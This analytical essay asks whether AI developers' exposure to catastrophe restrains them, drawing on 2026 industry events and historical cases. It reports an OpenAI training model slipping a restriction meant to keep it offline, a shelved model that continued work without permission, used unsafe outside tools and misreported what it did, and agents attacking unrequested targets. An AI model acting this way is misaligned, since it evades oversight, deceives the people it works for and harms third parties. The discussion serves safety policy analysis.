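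On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. The pause is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the incident did little harm and outsiders could not see the work that the company stopped. But the delay between the alarm and the end of the run would be a long time with a more capable model.

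Eight days later, OpenAI said that it would not release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that a more persistent model was also more likely to exceed its authority. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

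Concern for customers explains OpenAI's decision to shelve the release better than fear of the model does. OpenAI meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a bad product even if it could never hurt anyone. Shelving the release also did little to protect OpenAI's own staff, since the model already existed and the announcement did not rule out using it internally. Reputation probably mattered too, after a summer of incidents. OpenAI gave up little by shelving the release, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI #195* (2026).

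The faults that made GPT-6.1 a poor product are also faults that a dangerous system would have. While that remains true, a company can protect itself by pleasing its customers, even if its leaders don't fear being killed by their own AI. When a misaligned model satisfies customers and passes the tests, the wish to please customers no longer leads the company to take the care that fear of death would.

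### The call to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. In other words, people who would share their employers' fate if AI were misaligned said that this shared risk was not enough to make their employers slow down.

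Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* says he reportedly gave up unvested shares. Someone who gives up shares to leave probably believes what he says. But resigning hardly reduces his own danger, because the companies carry on without him, so conscience explains his choice at least as well as self-preservation.

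Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that Fudenberg and Koh set out to model. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI was now helping to build its successors, and development had accelerated sharply since the summer. The second was that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

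Amodei's plan has three steps: give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, have companies in democratic countries agree on speed limits, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

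Other AI leaders responded quickly to Amodei's essay calling for slower frontier development. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators as well, and Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Amodei had asked for a waiver from competition law so that companies could agree on limits. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for one before starting work on shared standards.

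Critics saw more ordinary motives. David Karpf, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley, writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says the company is expected to be worth more than $2 trillion once listed, and cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want relief from spending enormous sums on a race nobody can win.

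The call is not evidence of one motive over the other, since a frightened executive and a greedy one would both like their rivals to slow down. The steps a company takes alone are more informative. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access and could not veto their reports. This risked embarrassing the company, and METR did later criticise Anthropic's published account of its own acceleration. There is less evidence that Anthropic slowed down. In its assessment for October, a month after the essay, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier.

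Shared danger does seem to have made these leaders want an agreement, but that isn't enough to support the argument that each developer would hold back out of self-interest.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause development if necessary, even if other developers didn't. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that contains no such promise.

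Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post accompanying the new policy. Its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too inconclusive to persuade them. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

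Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

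Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats a company executive's remark to Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

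Anthropic replaced the old promise with published safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a risk report every three to six months. It also adopted commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

This reasoning contradicts premise 3 almost word for word. Anthropic says that its own restraint wouldn't make the world safer, not that the danger is small or that it would escape the harm. A developer in Tan's race would reach the same conclusion, which would also be convenient for a company that simply wanted to keep selling. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it describes, with one developer paused and careless rivals continuing, "has not yet arisen". When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic was the rival that kept going. This doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic thought its safeguards were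 sufficient. But it shows that one company's restraint achieves little if each rival decides for itself whether it needs to follow.

In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a second statement, this time criticising Amodei's company, Anthropic. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

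Amodei had answered the general charge in September. He argued that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, whereas a careful company that also succeeds commercially can push others to compete on safety. Some evidence supports this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But competition can also change the careful company, and by 2026 it had changed Anthropic's policy.

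Amodei mentions a personal reason for wanting AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He offers these experiences as a reason to care about everyone's health. The same consideration greatly raises the acceptable risk in Bostrom's calculation, where the benefit is a longer life.

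### Why people might build what they fear

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they campaign for an international ban. Readers often ask them why anyone would build it, given that the builders would die too. They acknowledge that their answers are guesses about what other people think, but they have known many of those people for years.

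One explanation is that each person thinks someone else will build dangerous AI anyway. An OpenAI researcher may believe that the company, or Google, will destroy the world whether or not he works there. If he takes the job, he at least gets a large salary, respect and a chance of being on the winning side. This applies premise 3 to a single employee, and Musk's remark about spectators fits it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the explanation is partly true but portrays people as more calculating than they are. They add that people did not say "China will do it first" when they founded OpenAI, and that this reply became common only later.

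They put more weight on habit, because people can get used to a high risk. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over a bridge's first fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. From the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients under anaesthetic died, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades because doctors thought it low compared with other medical risks. Simple monitoring standards later cut it about a hundredfold. This shows that a profession can accept needless deaths among its patients, but not that anaesthetists would have been as relaxed about a danger to themselves.

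Developers can be too optimistic about a danger even when they would be among its victims. People who start companies tend to overestimate their chances of success, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the risk of any setback at 20 per cent. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Inventors like him had every selfish reason to be careful. However, a list of inventors killed by their own inventions leaves out those whose caution kept them alive.

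A person can also accept an argument without feeling it. At a conference in 2015, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies". He may have been joking. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone who pictured his own friends dying could talk like that, and suspect that such remarks mostly made the speaker sound visionary. If they are right, people who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 or 25 per cent may not let that number influence their actions much. This would explain the gap between what developers say and what they do better than any calculation of payoffs, but it is very hard to test, because almost any calm statement could count as evidence for it.

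Who chooses to become a developer may matter as much as how developers think. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people who expected superintelligence to be lethal did not start companies to build it in 2015, and the founders had persuaded themselves that it would be all right. Fear might therefore deter most people and still fail to restrain the industry, because the people it deterred would not be in charge.

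A few people may not regard replacement by AI as a loss. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had argued with Musk about this years earlier. Musk said that competing machine minds would doom humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. The story is a second-hand account of a private argument between Page and Musk, who became rivals. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has himself asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and then asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Better evidence about the danger would not deter someone who firmly held this view, but nothing suggests that many executives do.

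*Making Sense of the Death Race* only briefly discusses Anthropic's stated reason for building AI, which is that having a careful developer at the front makes a bad outcome less likely. This may be a rationalisation, as Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say, or a sincere belief, whether right or wrong. Someone who believes it will see no conflict between fearing AI and building it, so fear will make them work harder.

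### Bankers, a submersible and the first atomic bomb

AI executives have not yet lived through a catastrophe, so evidence about exposed decision-makers has to come from other fields.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined whether American banks did better in the financial crisis if their chief executives had more of their own money at stake. For nearly 100 large banks, they compared what the chief executive owned and earned in 2006 with the bank's share returns and profitability from July 2007 to the end of 2008. The median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay.

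Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. The executives had not generally sold their shares in advance, and they lost roughly $30 million on average (median about $5 million). Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives probably took risks they wrongly thought would pay off for shareholders.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) reports that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in total through bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They lost a great deal when their banks collapsed, but they had already made so much that they were less exposed than their final losses suggest.

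The banking study is the closest of these examples to a systematic test, because it compares many people with different amounts at stake. It counts against the idea that more exposure reliably produces better decisions. It can't show that exposure has no effect, since confident executives may both buy more shares and take more risks. The stakes were also lower than in a catastrophe that killed everyone, because the bankers stood to lose money, not their lives, and most were still rich afterwards.

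Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, risked his own life in the submersible it built, Titan, which had an unusual carbon-fibre hull. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations after he criticised the hull, and more than three dozen specialists signed a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. Rush thought people in the industry were using safety to obstruct innovation. After a dive in July 2022, those aboard heard a loud bang, and the hull's sensors then gave different readings. OceanGate took Titan out again the next year. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush, who was piloting it, and the four other people aboard. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the disaster had been preventable.

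Rush's case shows that a confident person may carry on even when his own life is at risk, experts have warned him and an earlier failure has served as a warning. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember Titan for its failure. Most builders of deep-diving passenger submersibles had submitted their vessels to independent certification, and their safety record was excellent. Perhaps fear for themselves helped to make them careful. If so, the comparison is still bad news for AI, because a single overconfident AI developer could kill people who had no part in its project, while Rush's overconfidence killed the five people in his vessel.

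The scientists who built the first atomic bomb were much more cautious about the danger, raised by Edward Teller in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry so seriously that he travelled to see Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, who later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Hans Bethe's calculations soon suggested that the reaction could not sustain itself. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave the fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos report finished a year after the first test. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, even on assumptions chosen to make ignition more likely.

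In a 1959 interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had worked out such a probability and said the reaction was impossible. Amodei's figure of ten per cent is more than 30,000 times the reported threshold.

The Los Alamos case is the best historical support for the shared-fate argument. People in a desperate race, who feared that Germany would get the bomb first, paused to check whether their own work would kill them, and at least one of their leaders said he would rather lose the war than take that risk. But the check took little effort, and they concluded that they could continue, so nobody learned whether they would have stopped. They also had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react, while AI developers have no comparable way to calculate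 what a new system will do. Even predictions based on good theory can be wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.
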